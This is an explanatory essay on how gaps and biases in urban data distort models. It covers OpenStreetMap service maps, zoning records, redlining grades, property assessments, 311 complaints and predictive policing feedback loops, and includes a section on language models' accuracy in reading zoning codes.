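The "15-minute city" is a planning idea that residents should be able to reach everyday services within 15 minutes on foot or by bicycle. Bruno, Melo and colleagues (2024) measure how close cities come to this in *A universal framework for inclusive 15-minute cities*. They divide each city into hexagons with 200-metre sides and, for each hexagon, find the 20 nearest services in each of nine categories, such as food, learning and healthcare. The average walking time to these services is the hexagon's proximity time. A city's score is the share of its population living in hexagons with a proximity time of 15 minutes or less. The service and street data come from OpenStreetMap, and the population data come from WorldPop.

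Missing services lengthen the measured time. If services are spread evenly and volunteers have mapped a random quarter of them, the search for 20 has to cover four times the area, which means walking about twice as far. In general, when a share s is on the map,

measured time ≈ true time / √s

Suppose the true time is 8 minutes in Hillside and 9 minutes in Creekside, and that Hillside's services are all on the map.

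| Share of Creekside's services on the map | Creekside's measured time | Share of the two neighbourhoods' residents within 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9 minutes | 100% |
| A quarter | 18 minutes | 50% |
| None in or near Creekside | Not calculated | 100% |

The last row looks the way it does because the researchers leave out hexagons with no mapped services nearby. A half-mapped neighbourhood therefore looks badly served, while a completely unmapped one is left out, which improves the city's score. Population errors make this worse. If the population grid put 14,571 people in Creekside and 87,429 in Hillside, the score in the middle row would be 86% instead of 50%.

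The study's walking times, city scores and inequality measures all depend on the mapped services. So does its estimate of what share of existing services a city would have to move to serve everyone equally, which exceeds 70% in some North American cities.

One simulation uses no list of existing services, but starts with an empty city and repeatedly places a service near the largest unserved population until 90% of residents live within 15 minutes of one. Mumbai would need 0.45 services per 1,000 residents, Bogotá 0.56 and Atlanta more than 15. Gaps in the service map don't affect where the simulation places services, unless the researchers had already dropped unmapped hexagons from its grid.

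These results still depend on the street map and the population grid. Bruno and colleagues consider WorldPop generally reliable, but if it wrongly placed Creekside's residents in Hillside, the simulation would put their services there too. *Differences between gridded population data impact measures of geographic access to healthcare*, a study of sub-Saharan Africa, attributes most of the differences in measured access to the grids' settlement data, how they distribute people and the size of their census areas.

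### Checking the map of one city

An analyst can check a building map in a few days using two independent data sources and recent images. OpenStreetMap and Overture are not independent, because Overture includes OpenStreetMap data. OpenStreetMap's source tags usually identify software-generated outlines that volunteers added, so the analyst can remove those before comparing it with Google's or Microsoft's data.

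The next step is to sort the city's blocks by income and draw a random sample from each group, perhaps 20 blocks each from the poorest, middle and richest thirds. Informal settlements need their own group if income figures don't cover them. The sample must include blocks that are empty on both maps, since a settlement missing from both would otherwise go undetected. Someone then marks every building in a recent image of each block, checking most carefully where the maps disagree.

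Suppose the sampled blocks in Creekside contain 1,000 buildings. Of these, 500 are on both maps, 100 are only on OpenStreetMap, 250 are only on the machine-made map, and 150 are on neither. OpenStreetMap is therefore 60% complete, the machine-made map 75%, and the two together 85%. Without the images, the analyst could use the census formula to estimate the total as 600 × 750 / 500 = 900. That is too low because both maps tend to miss the same small shacks.

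The map and the reference images should be from about the same time, because new houses in a fast-growing settlement can look like mapping errors. When Balogun and colleagues matched one settlement layer to the dates of their reference images, its accuracy score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.06 on average and by 0.35 in one city.

Images rarely show whether a building is a clinic, so checking services requires a second list, such as the health ministry's register, and visits or phone calls in the sampled blocks. Official registers may leave out private and informal clinics, which residents can often name. Blocks that nobody has checked should stay blank in the data instead of getting a zero.

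## Checking zoning, property and historical lending records

A zoning record shows what the owner may build on a piece of land, which can differ from what a building map shows there. An apartment block can stand where the current rules allow only detached houses, because new rules usually don't apply to existing buildings. A field can stay empty for decades even though the rules allow towers on it. Zoning records also don't show how many people live on the land or what they earn.

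A zoning record consists of a map that divides a town into districts and a text, the zoning code, that sets the rules for each district. *A National Zoning Atlas to Inform Housing Research, Policy, and Public Participation* (Xu, Markley and colleagues, 2023) describes how one American project combines the two. For every district, analysts record whether the code allows buildings with one, two, three, and four or more homes by right, only after a public hearing, or not at all. A project allowed by right needs no hearing or special permit if it meets the written rules. The analysts also record lot sizes, height limits, parking requirements and other features, more than 100 in all.

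An analyst who records only whether a zoning code allows apartments will overestimate how much housing the rules permit. Bronin (2026) points out in *The Road to Producing More Housing Passes Through Meaningful Local Zoning Reforms* that a city can allow apartments and still prevent them with hearings, low height caps, large minimum lot sizes or parking requirements.

District labels can also mislead. Halifax, Canada, publishes its zone boundaries, but each part of the city has its own by-law, which defines what a label such as "RR" means there. For *Housing Potential Common Data Model and City Digital Twin* (2026), researchers had to read the Bedford by-law by hand to learn that a lot in its RR zone must cover at least five acres (two hectares). A model that treats a label as the same category everywhere may combine areas with different rules.

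State law can also override the local code. The American Planning Association's *State Limits on Local Zoning* (2026) counts 18 American states that limit local restrictions on accessory dwellings (small second homes on a house lot). Eight states limit zoning that permits only one house per lot. California and Vermont have nearly abolished it, so an owner there may have the right to build two houses on a lot where the local map shows one.

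### How a zoning rule turns into a growth forecast

Elm Park and Mill Lane are two invented neighbourhoods that people want to live in equally. Each has 1,000 parcels, and ten years ago each parcel had one house. The zoning code allows one detached house per parcel in Elm Park and up to four homes per parcel in Mill Lane. Since then, owners in each neighbourhood have rebuilt 50 parcels, putting one new house on each in Elm Park and four homes on each in Mill Lane.

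| | Elm Park | Mill Lane |
|---|---|---|
| Homes the code allows per parcel | 1 | 4 |
| Homes ten years ago | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Homes today | 1,000 | 1,150 |
| Forecast growth, if the next decade repeats the last | 0 | 150 |
| Further homes the code allows | 0 | 2,850 |

A model trained on past building predicts no growth in Elm Park, so the city extends its sewers and bus routes in Mill Lane instead. When someone proposes apartments in Elm Park, officials can reply that the forecast shows no demand there and that the sewers have no spare capacity. The forecast resulted from the zoning rule but now seems to justify it. Police forecasts can create a similar loop when police patrol where they made arrests before.

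Testing the model against later years would not reveal the problem, because if the rule stays, Elm Park adds no homes and the forecast is exactly right. But the forecast does not show how many people would move there under a different rule.

The rule also keeps Elm Park expensive. Suppose a parcel costs US$400,000 and a house costs US$300,000 to build, so a new home costs US$700,000. If the code allowed four homes, the parcel might sell for US$600,000, or US$150,000 per home. If each of these smaller homes cost US$200,000 to build, a new home would cost US$350,000. Households that can afford that but not US$700,000 cannot buy a new home in Elm Park today. An income layer then shows a neighbourhood of high earners, and a model that uses it can wrongly predict that only high earners want to live there.

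Developers in Greenwich, Connecticut, built more than 500 apartments in three large buildings between 1945 and 1955, according to Brookings' *How restrictive zoning shut the middle class out of Greenwich, Conn*. In 1968 the town rezoned large parts of four sought-after neighbourhoods for single-family homes only, and construction of new multifamily housing stopped. A growth model trained on data from the following decades would have had almost no examples of apartment construction.

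Prices can help an analyst tell whether construction is low because of a lack of permission or a lack of demand. When little is being built, low prices suggest that few people want to move in, while high prices suggest that something is limiting supply. Bartik, Gupta and Milo (2026), in *The Costs of Housing Regulation*, find low construction and high prices in American municipalities with large minimum lots and slow approval procedures. Steep land or a shortage of builders could also produce this pattern, so it is a reason to read the zoning code but doesn't prove that zoning is the cause.

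Another approach is to count how many more homes the rules allow, as in the last row of the table. *Built out cities*, by Monkkonen, Manville and Lens, uses California cities' own estimates of this capacity to measure regulation. A city that wants to avoid rezoning has a reason to overstate its capacity. Capacity is also only an upper limit on how many homes get added, and most owners in Mill Lane, for example, did not rebuild.

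Adding the zoning rule to the growth model as an input only partly helps it predict what would happen if the rule changed. If every detached-only district in the training data is also expensive and far from the centre, the model cannot separate the effect of the rule from the effects of price and distance. It also needs data from places that changed their rules.

### Who lives under which rules

The most quoted American zoning figures come from Connecticut, the first state with a complete zoning atlas. Route Fifty's *Digital Atlas Could Reveal Zoning's Social Impact* reports that 91% of the state allows single-family homes by right and 2% allows multifamily housing. DesegregateCT's *Connecticut Zoning Atlas* gives the shares by building type: 90.6% of land for one home, 27.6% for two, 2.5% for three, and 2.2% for four or more. The 2% figure for multifamily housing therefore excludes two-family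 houses.

The 91% includes land where the code also allows other housing. The code allows only single-family homes on about 62% of the land, according to Governing, a magazine about state and local government. The two figures are easy to confuse. NLIHC's *Restrictive Zoning Laws in Connecticut Are Correlated with Racial and Economic Segregation* describes 62% as the share that allows single-family homes by right. A data column called "single-family zoning" could contain either measure, so anyone using one should check which it is. Both figures are shares of land area, so a hectare of woodland counts as much as a hectare in the middle of Hartford.

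When the Urban Institute, a research organisation, compared Connecticut's zoning districts with census data, it found that single-family areas had higher home values, higher incomes and more white residents. But the pattern does not hold between towns. Route Fifty reports that single-family neighbourhoods in the major cities are often much more diverse than multifamily neighbourhoods in the suburbs. A model that used zoning as a proxy for income across the state would probably overestimate incomes in city neighbourhoods of detached houses and underestimate them in suburban apartment districts. Comparing districts within one town avoids some of this error.

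Zoning rules also differ a lot between cities of similar size. Of Connecticut's eight large cities, three allow buildings with four or more homes by right on over 40% of their land, and four allow them on less than 10%. A single rate for large cities would therefore describe few of them well.

Bartik and colleagues measured zoning rules in more than 5,800 American municipalities. In single-family areas, 66% of town-wide minimum lot sizes are above 5,000 square feet (about 465 m²), and 7% are above half an acre (about 2,000 m²). Strict minimums are most common in affluent, mostly white suburbs. Only 5% of municipalities prohibit multifamily housing altogether, compared with 10% in high-income areas.

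That 5% seems low beside the Connecticut figures because it counts towns rather than land. A town that allows apartments on a single block counts as allowing them, even if it forbids them on the other 99% of its land. Data with one answer per town can therefore make exclusion look rare. Measuring how much land each rule covers requires district boundaries.

### Codes and settlements missing from the record

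Nobody has counted how many American localities have zoning. Bronin puts the number with the legal power to zone at more than 33,000, and the National Zoning Atlas estimates that about 30,000 use it. By July 2026 the Atlas, which Bronin helped build, covered more than 90 million parcels and the places where two-thirds of Americans live. Russo (2026) reports in *Sara Bronin of Land Use Labs* that Bronin's company, Land Use Labs, launched a software platform in November 2026 after six years of gathering zoning data.

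A few large cities hold so many people that two-thirds of the population can live in far fewer than two-thirds of localities. The gaps are probably mainly in small places, where Xu and colleagues found that officials often had no digital map to share. Without one, the Atlas's teams have to compare a scanned map with property boundaries and assign each parcel to a district. This work is slow, and an earlier map of 101 municipalities in eastern Massachusetts took ten years.

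Collections of the legal texts have a similar gap. Bartik and colleagues obtained codes for 25% of American municipalities and 6% of townships. These cover 63% of the people living under municipal zoning, because larger places are more likely to publish online. Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues (2026), in *Freeing the Law with LOCUS*, gathered 9,239 city and county codes. They had to search publishers' websites one by one because no central registry lists where each code is.

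Their simplified version includes counties with 94% of the American population but keeps only one code per county, usually the longer of the county's own code and its largest city's. A suburb with two-acre lots would appear under the code of the city next door. That is harmless for studying how laws are written, but it would erase the differences between city and suburb that a housing model needs.

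A blank area on a zoning map can mean that a place has no zoning or that nobody has collected its code. A model that treats every blank as "no restrictions" will predict too much building in some strict small towns. The National Zoning Atlas' *Status Map By State* has separate counts for places without zoning and places with incomplete information, and an urban model should keep the same distinction. The distinction matters for forecasts because much construction happens where municipal codes don't apply. Bartik, Gupta and Milo (2024) reported that Americans build homes disproportionately in unincorporated areas, which belong to no municipality. The 2026 version of their paper does not list this among its main findings.

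Informal settlements raise a harder problem, because official records may show the land as uninhabited. Suppose 60,000 people live in Creekside, but the zoning map shows it as a green reserve and the property register lists it as one vacant parcel owned by the state. A model that caps homes at the legal limit would place nobody there, and a model that searches for cheap, vacant sites for a bus depot would rank it near the top. The records may correctly describe the land's legal status, so the error lies in using them to describe how the land is actually used.

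A simple check is to overlay a building map on the parcels that the property register lists as vacant or the zoning map reserves for non-residential use, and flag those with many roofs. If the building map also misses the settlement, a recent image will usually show it. The model's input data should then keep "legally vacant" and "occupied" as separate columns, because replacing one with the other would lose information that residents may need in a dispute over eviction.

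### How accurately language models read zoning codes

Reading 30,000 zoning codes by hand is expensive, so researchers have turned to large language models. Bartik and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to answer 20 questions about each code, such as whether it allows apartments by right and what the smallest legal lot is. New York's code was too long for the model to process at once, so their software splits every code into short passages, ranks them by how closely they match the question in meaning, and gives the model about 3,000 words of the best matches. The model must cite the passages behind its answer so a person can check it.

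In a test on 30 randomly chosen Massachusetts towns that human experts had already classified, the model answered 96% of yes/no questions correctly, and its numerical answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the experts'. When given the original questions without further help, it scored 83.5% and 0.72. Background notes on what each question meant improved the yes/no answers most. Splitting a question into steps improved the numerical answers most, for example by first listing the districts that allow houses and then finding the lot width required in each.

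These scores are less reassuring than they look. The researchers rechecked the experts' answers only where the model disagreed with them, so if both gave the same wrong answer, it counted as correct. The correlation would stay at 0.87 if the model doubled every lot size, so it is a weak measure of errors in square metres. High scores are also easy to get when nearly all the answers are the same. The model was right in all 30 towns about whether the code allowed multifamily housing, but if the national 5% rate of bans held in that sample, only one or two of the towns banned it.

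Accuracy was lower outside the towns where the researchers developed the method. It was 89% for lot and building rules in 30 California municipalities, after they dropped ambiguous cases. *Large Language Models and Quantifying the Regulatory Expenses of Affordable Housing* (Xu, 2025) reports 85–95% accuracy for more than 20 California cities.

Small error rates compound when a decision depends on several rules. Whether a 20-home building is legal on a parcel may depend on the permitted use, lot size, height limit, parking requirement and approval procedure. If the model gets each rule right 96% of the time and the errors are unrelated, it gets all five right 0.96^5 ≈ 82% of the time. At 89% per rule, this falls to 56%.

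Peskoff and colleagues used language models for the simpler task of labeling passages of local law by type and topic. They had a stronger model recheck the 5.5% of labels that seemed hardest, and it agreed with 64,977 of 108,889, or about 60%. No lawyer decided which model was right, but the result suggests that mistakes are concentrated in a small set of difficult passages, which people could review first.

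GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old, and current models would probably do better on the same questions, but they would not fix the other weaknesses. Bartik and colleagues collected their zoning codes in autumn 2023, so later reforms are missing. *Zoning in American Cities* (Salazar-Miranda and Talen, 2025) also uses codes downloaded in 2023. It gives each of 2,723 places a single score for how closely its code resembles a "form-based" one, which regulates the shape of buildings more than their use. A score for a whole town can't show which rules apply in which neighbourhoods.

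### The dispute over the redlining maps

In the late 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), an American federal agency that refinanced mortgages, graded neighbourhoods in more than 150 cities from A, the best, to D, "hazardous". Surveyors considered rents, incomes and the presence of ethnic minorities. The maps showed D areas in red, and "redlining" came to mean refusing credit because of where a home is. Urban models sometimes use the grades as an input because D areas still tend to be poorer. Researchers disagree about how much of this difference the maps caused.

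The economists Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder argue that the 1930s maps did lasting damage. They compared neighbourhoods on either side of the maps' boundaries and found that the lower-graded side later had less home ownership, lower house values and more segregation. They reached similar conclusions by comparing cities just above and below the agency's population cutoff for mapping.

However, Price Fishback and other economic historians found that the HOLC lent widely in the neighbourhoods it marked red, including to Black homeowners. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insured private mortgages, was already avoiding those areas before the maps existed and changed little afterwards. On this account, the maps mostly reflected existing segregation and disadvantage.

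Surveyors often drew boundaries where neighbourhoods already differed, so a study that looks only at the present will tend to attribute older differences to the maps. Suppose home ownership was 15 percentage points lower on the D side of a boundary in 1930 and 20 points lower in 1980. The maps can account for only about five points of the 1980 gap, unless the gap would have narrowed without them.

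Gupta (2022), in *Coloring Inside the Lines*, tested how well the old HOLC lines match today's racial boundaries in 11 cities and boroughs. A computer generated thousands of alternative maps by repeatedly moving blocks between neighbouring districts. Each map's segregation score is 0 if every district has the city's racial mix and 1 if each group lives entirely apart. In Baltimore the HOLC map scored 0.201 and the alternatives averaged 0.143. In Atlanta the scores were much closer, at 0.190 and 0.178. The HOLC lines still match segregation better than random ones, at least in some cities, but the test cannot show whether they caused it or traced it, because lines of either kind would score above random ones.

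In *From Pixels to Urban Policy-Intelligence* (2025), Howell, Wu and colleagues studied 1,145 small census areas around Phoenix and report that the estimated effect of redlining shrank as they added controls for residents' characteristics, postcode and conditions in adjacent areas. In their preferred model, poverty was still 0.35 standard deviations higher in redlined areas. The controls may remove older differences between areas that redlining did not cause, which would make the smaller estimate more accurate. But if redlining lowered residents' education or income, controlling for these removes part of its real effect.

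Claims about pollution face the same difficulty. *Using Machine Learning in Analyzing Air Quality Discrepancies of Environmental Impact* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the middle half of nitrogen dioxide readings in Baltimore's D areas ran from 16.7 to 18.8 parts per billion, above the corresponding range of 11.7 to 16.2 in C areas. The comparison can't support the paper's conclusion that the old grades influence pollution more than residents' race does. If surveyors gave low grades to areas beside factories, railways and main roads, the pollution may have come before the grade. The averages by race also mix people from all over the city, so they would differ less than the averages by grade even if neither had any effect. In a 2022 letter in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, G. A. Gomby questions using the maps to support claims of environmental injustice.

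None of this puts federal discrimination in doubt. *Predicting the Past* (Bhaskar, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the FHA's 1936 manual told appraisers to give a neighbourhood's racial make-up more weight than the features of the house. By the 1940s, similar homes that had once been comparably priced were appraised very differently in white neighbourhoods and communities of colour. To help measure the change, the researchers digitised property cards from Hamilton County, Ohio, which includes Cincinnati, and extracted values mostly from 1933. Many other counties still keep such cards on paper. The sample covers homes built before 1930 that current records still list, so it probably leaves out neighbourhoods that the authorities later demolished, where the losses may have been greatest.

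The dispute over whether HOLC grades caused poverty or merely recorded it matters less for a model's accuracy than for its interpretation. A grade can improve a prediction of poverty in either case. But the grade's coefficient is not an estimate of what redlining did, so a planner should not use it to predict the benefit of undoing redlining. To estimate the causal effect, an analyst has to include conditions from before the maps, such as home ownership, rents and racial composition in the 1930 census.

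Whether to include a HOLC grade also depends on the model's purpose. In a forecast of where private investment will succeed, using the grade would penalise the same neighbourhoods a second time, partly because of who lived there in the 1930s. In a programme to repair past harm, the grade might be a reasonable criterion, but grades alone would miss some of the people affected because FHA practice extended beyond the HOLC maps.

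Ungraded land needs its own category, because giving it an average grade would record an assessment that nobody made. This land includes places the agency never visited and suburbs that developers built later, many of them for white buyers only.

### Assessed values and cheaper homes

Models of wealth, housing cost or flood damage often use assessed values, which local officials estimate to charge property tax. In many American jurisdictions, officials value cheap homes at a larger share of their market price than expensive ones. Christopher Berry of the University of Chicago compared assessments with millions of sales and found that the effective tax rate on homes in the cheapest tenth of a jurisdiction was, on average, more than double the rate on homes in the most expensive tenth. The economists Carlos Avenancio-León and Troup Howard found that Black and Hispanic residents had a tax burden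 10–13% higher than white residents for the same public services.

One reason is that assessors usually estimate a home's value from sales of similar homes. Their records may include floor area and the number of bedrooms but not a leaking roof or a noisy street. The estimates therefore shrink toward the mean, as the São Paulo income predictions did.

Suppose a home worth US$100,000 is assessed at US$120,000, and one worth US$500,000 is assessed at US$450,000. At a tax rate of 1% of assessed value, the owners pay US$1,200 and US$4,500, or 1.2% and 0.9% of their homes' value. A model trained on these assessments would value the second home at 3.75 times the first, when it is worth five times as much. If a repair programme used these values to select neighbourhoods with averages below US$110,000, it would exclude a neighbourhood of homes like the first. Testing the model on other assessed values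 would not reveal the error.

Sale prices are the natural data for checking assessments, but a careless comparison will exaggerate the bias because prices vary partly by chance. If two identical homes are each worth US$200,000 and assessed at that value, one might sell for US$180,000 because its owner is in a hurry, and the other for US$220,000 because a buyer especially wants it. Dividing assessment by price gives 1.11 for the cheaper sale and 0.91 for the more expensive one, so the assessor seems to favour expensive homes even though both assessments were correct. The gap Berry found is so large that this kind of chance variation is unlikely to explain all of it.

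An analyst can reduce the problem by grouping homes by neighbourhood instead of by sale price, and taking the median ratio of assessment to price in each neighbourhood. Luck in individual sales mostly cancels out within each neighbourhood. If the ratio is 1.2 in poor neighbourhoods and 0.9 in rich ones, sale prices are the better label. The analyst should exclude forced sales and sales between relatives, and check how many sales remain in each area. Creekside may have none on record, because residents without title can't register a sale.

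## Checking records that depend on complaints, policing and phones

A sale appears in a property register only if somebody registers it, and several other city records have the same weakness. A complaint line holds the potholes that residents reported, a police database holds the crimes that officers recorded, and phone location data hold the trips that an app happened to log. Each of these records mixes two things:

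recorded rate = true rate × reporting rate

The reporting rate is the chance that an event gets into the record. Suppose Hillside and Creekside each have 100 potholes, and residents report 60% of them in Hillside and 30% in Creekside. A repair model trained on complaints has data on 60 potholes in Hillside and 30 in Creekside, so a city that follows it sends Hillside two-thirds of the road crews, although the need is equal.

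More complaint data won't expose the mistake. Creekside's 30 complaints could come from 30 potholes that residents always report or from 300 that they report a tenth of the time. An analyst needs other information to separate how often potholes occur from how often residents report them.

### Complaint lines

New York's 311 service receives more than 3 million reports a year from residents about problems such as rats and broken street lamps. Some of these reports concern a problem that somebody else has already reported. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) use these duplicates to estimate reporting rates without knowing how many problems there were.

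The first report establishes that a problem exists. Any silence after that must come from residents not reporting, since the problem is certainly there. The method assumes that reports of a problem arrive independently, at a constant average rate of λ per day, so the average wait for the first report is 1/λ days. The estimate for one type of problem in one area is

λ = repeat reports / days of observation

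with both figures added up over all the reported problems. Observation starts just after the first report and ends when the city inspects or repairs the problem, or after a fixed limit. The end point matters. If the analyst stopped just before the second report, the count of repeats would always be zero, whatever the true rate.

Suppose Hillside's 60 reported potholes received 31 repeat reports over a combined 1,000 days of observation, and Creekside's 30 received six over 500 days. Then λ is 0.031 in Hillside and 0.012 in Creekside, so the average waits are about 32 and 83 days. Under the same assumptions, the chance that a pothole lasting T days gets at least one report is 1 − e^(−λT). If potholes last 30 days, that is about 61% in Hillside and 30% in Creekside. Dividing the number of reported potholes by these shares gives about 99 potholes in each area, close to the true 100.

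With only six repeats, however, chance could easily move that number by two or three, which would put Creekside's total anywhere from about 75 to 155. The final step also requires a guess about how long unreported potholes last. Liu and colleagues estimate only the reporting delay, and they fit one regression to many thousands of reports instead of analysing each neighbourhood separately.

The New York data cover 223,416 requests about street trees between mid-2017 and mid-2020. For a hazardous tree in poor condition, the estimated average reporting delay was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For roots damaging a pavement or sewer, it was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. The gap was wider between small areas, with reports coming about three times as fast in downtown Manhattan as in Queens. The fitted model treats two-thirds of incidents as getting no repeat reports,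 so the ratios between places are more trustworthy than the delays in days.

Areas with more white residents, more graduates and higher incomes reported faster, though each relation was fairly weak. Areas with one standard deviation more white residents had a reporting rate about 6% higher. The share of residents in poverty had no clear relation with reporting when tested by itself. The researchers also analysed over 900,000 reports in Chicago, where some demographic patterns differed from New York's, so one city's reporting rates can't be applied to another.

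Slow reporting caused only part of the delay. The city resolved the most dangerous tree problems within two days of when they occurred in Manhattan and within 14 days in Queens. In the Bronx, residents reported problems quickly but the city took long to respond, so advertising the complaint line there would do little to shorten the delay.

The method works for problems in public places, which strangers notice separately, but not for bedbugs in a block of flats where the tenants talk to each other. It also needs an agency that logs duplicate reports instead of deleting them.

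#### Using the neighbours and the inspectors

Floods tend to cover adjacent areas, so reports from neighbouring areas can also help show whether a place with no reports flooded. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2023) uses this method for New York after Hurricane Ida in 2021. The model assumes that a census tract is more likely to have flooded if its neighbours did, and that nobody reports a flood that didn't happen.

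Suppose reports from neighbouring tracts suggest an 80% chance that a tract flooded, but nobody there has complained. If its residents report 90% of floods, the chance falls to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.20), or about 29%. If they report 30%, it falls only to 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.20), or about 74%, so an inspector should still go there. The model estimated higher reporting rates in tracts with more white residents, higher incomes and more owner-occupied homes.

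The model used only reports from roughly the first four hours of the storm, and it predicted later flood reports better than simpler models did. This is useful to an emergency service, but it is weaker evidence about floods that nobody reported, because the test data are also complaints.

Inspections provide a better test of complaint records. Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, combined 9.6 million New York complaints of 139 types with about a million inspection ratings for five of those types, such as street condition and rodents. When they trained a model on complaints alone, its predicted ratings correlated with the inspectors' at 0.10, and adding inspections to the training data raised the correlation to 0.53. At the same level of actual disrepair, neighbourhoods with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents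 were more likely to complain.

However, the complaints-only model was much better at predicting future complaints, with a correlation of 0.54 compared with 0.24 for the other model. A city that chose between the two by testing them on next year's complaints would pick the one whose predictions barely reflect the actual condition of the streets.

A planner can run the same kind of comparison with far less data. The inspections have to be independent of complaints, or they will miss the same problems. Balachandar and colleagues could not tell from the rodent data why an inspector visited a building, so they kept only visits where inspectors checked many other buildings in the same tract that week, a sign of a scheduled sweep. Where a city has no routine inspections, it can send a crew to randomly chosen streets in richer and poorer areas and check whether each defect they find is in the complaint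 file. If the crew finds 40 potholes in Creekside and 12 are on file, the reporting rate is about 30%, with a standard error of seven percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish it from Hillside's 60%.

### Crime records and the feedback loop

A crime enters a police database only if somebody reports it and an officer then records it. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses supply about 80% of reported crimes and police at the scene about 6%. Records of offences without a victim who complains, such as drug possession, depend much more on where officers look. Isaac's *Human in the Loop* (2018) reports that New York arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003 after the police changed their enforcement strategy, an increase unlikely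 to reflect a matching rise in public use.

Predictive policing software uses past records to choose where to send patrols. The best-known product, PredPol, borrowed its model from earthquake research. It divides a city into squares and calculates

expected crime = background rate + the sum of θω × e^(−ω × days since each recent crime)

Here θ is the expected number of further crimes that one crime triggers nearby, and ω controls how quickly that effect fades. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) relays an objection to the earthquake analogy, that police patrols are not everywhere, whereas seismographs detect an earthquake wherever it happens.

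Suppose Hillside and Creekside have equal crime, but past patrols recorded 10 crimes in Hillside and 20 in Creekside. Each day the department sends its one patrol to the area with more records, and the patrol finds and records one crime. After 100 days Creekside has 120 records and Hillside still has 10, so Creekside's share has risen from 67% to 92%. Because every new record seems to confirm the prediction, a test on later records would not reveal the error, as with the zoning forecast for Elm Park.

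Choosing which area to patrol at random, with odds proportional to each area's records, helps less than one might expect. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) studies this rule for two areas and one officer, with the goal that an area with 55% of the crime should get 55% of the policing. If the two areas have equal crime, an area that starts with 67% of the records keeps that share on average, so the old error persists. If one area has slightly more crime, its share drifts toward 100%, because the officer goes there more often and finds more crime on each visit.

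Residents' reports weaken the loop because they come in regardless of where the patrol is. In the first example, if people in each area also reported one crime a day, the totals after 100 days would be 220 for Creekside and 110 for the other area, and Creekside's share would stay at 67%.

#### Oakland, 2016

Kristian Lum and William Isaac did the first widely known check of this kind. They ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's drug crime records and compared the results with estimates of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey and a synthetic population of the city. Estimated drug use was spread across Oakland, but the police records were concentrated in West Oakland and Fruitvale, which are mostly non-white and poor. The algorithm would have sent police mainly to the areas with the most records, targeting Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.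 When the researchers gave simulated patrols a 20% chance of finding extra crime in the targeted squares, the algorithm's crime predictions for those squares rose steadily.

Some criticism of this study is fair. It was a simulation and, as The Markup (2021) notes, it used no predictions that PredPol had made for a police force. The company also said that it did not predict drug crime. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that the study used drug crime because a health survey offered an independent baseline, and that any model trained on the same records would have given similar results. Lum also argues that most drug use happens indoors, so home addresses are a reasonable guide to where it occurs. But drug crime is close to a worst case, since officers find so much of it themselves. The feedback loop should be weaker for burglary, which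 police usually learn about from victims.

#### Baltimore, 2026

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) examines whether predictive policing was worse than the method it replaced. Police forces have long smoothed past crimes into hot-spot maps and sent officers to the areas of highest density. The study compares PredPol's algorithm with two such maps, one using the last month of records and the other a year or more.

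Each simulation began on 1 January 2019 and ran for 300 days on Baltimore's crime records. Each day the algorithm placed officers, who detected a crime in their neighbourhood with probability 1 − 0.5^k, where k is the number of officers there. One officer therefore had a 50% chance of detecting a crime, and three had an 87.5% chance. The detected crimes then went into the next day's data. The eight settings varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes covered (all crimes or only aggravated assaults), and whether the data included residents' reports of a random 40% of crimes. The researchers ran each setting 20 times.

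On average over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in average share of police in five settings, and in police relative to crime in six. The one-year map usually had the largest racial gap. Replacing PredPol with an old-fashioned map would therefore have worsened the results in most of these simulations, at least at first.

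The results for change over time are less favourable to PredPol. The table shows the number of settings, out of eight, in which each kind of inequality grew during the simulation.

| Inequality that grew | PredPol | One-month map | One-year map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between individual neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Between Black and white neighbourhoods, police share | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Between Black and white neighbourhoods, police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |

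By the last day, the one-year map was the most accurate method in six settings. A long history changes slowly, so a few weeks of skewed patrols affect it less. A longer simulation might have reversed the ranking, and a city that tested the software for a few months could easily miss the change.

The direction of the drift also depended on which crimes the data included. With aggravated assaults alone, PredPol moved officers toward Black neighbourhoods, as the Oakland study would suggest. With all crimes, it moved them toward white neighbourhoods in most settings, and the places it over-policed most often included Mount Vernon and Canton. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most simulations. Some of the apparent improvements in racial equality came from this movement, because shifting police from one group's neighbourhoods toward the other's narrows the gap at first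 but may then reopen it in the opposite direction.

The researchers made a large assumption by treating the police database as a complete list of crimes, so any bias already in Baltimore's records counts as true crime. They also used the same 40% reporting rate everywhere, which leaves out uneven reporting by residents, and assumed that patrols deter nobody. The results are good evidence that the loop exists in hot-spot maps as well as newer software, but weaker evidence about which neighbourhoods a real system would over-police.

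#### Victims also report unevenly

Some forces try to avoid the loop by using only crimes that victims report. This removes the patrols' influence, but the data still depend on which residents report crimes. Isaac cites American survey data for 1973–2005 in which victims reported only 40% of nonlethal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes, and non-white and male victims were less likely to report. In Milwaukee, residents of minority neighbourhoods made an estimated 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat Frank Jude.

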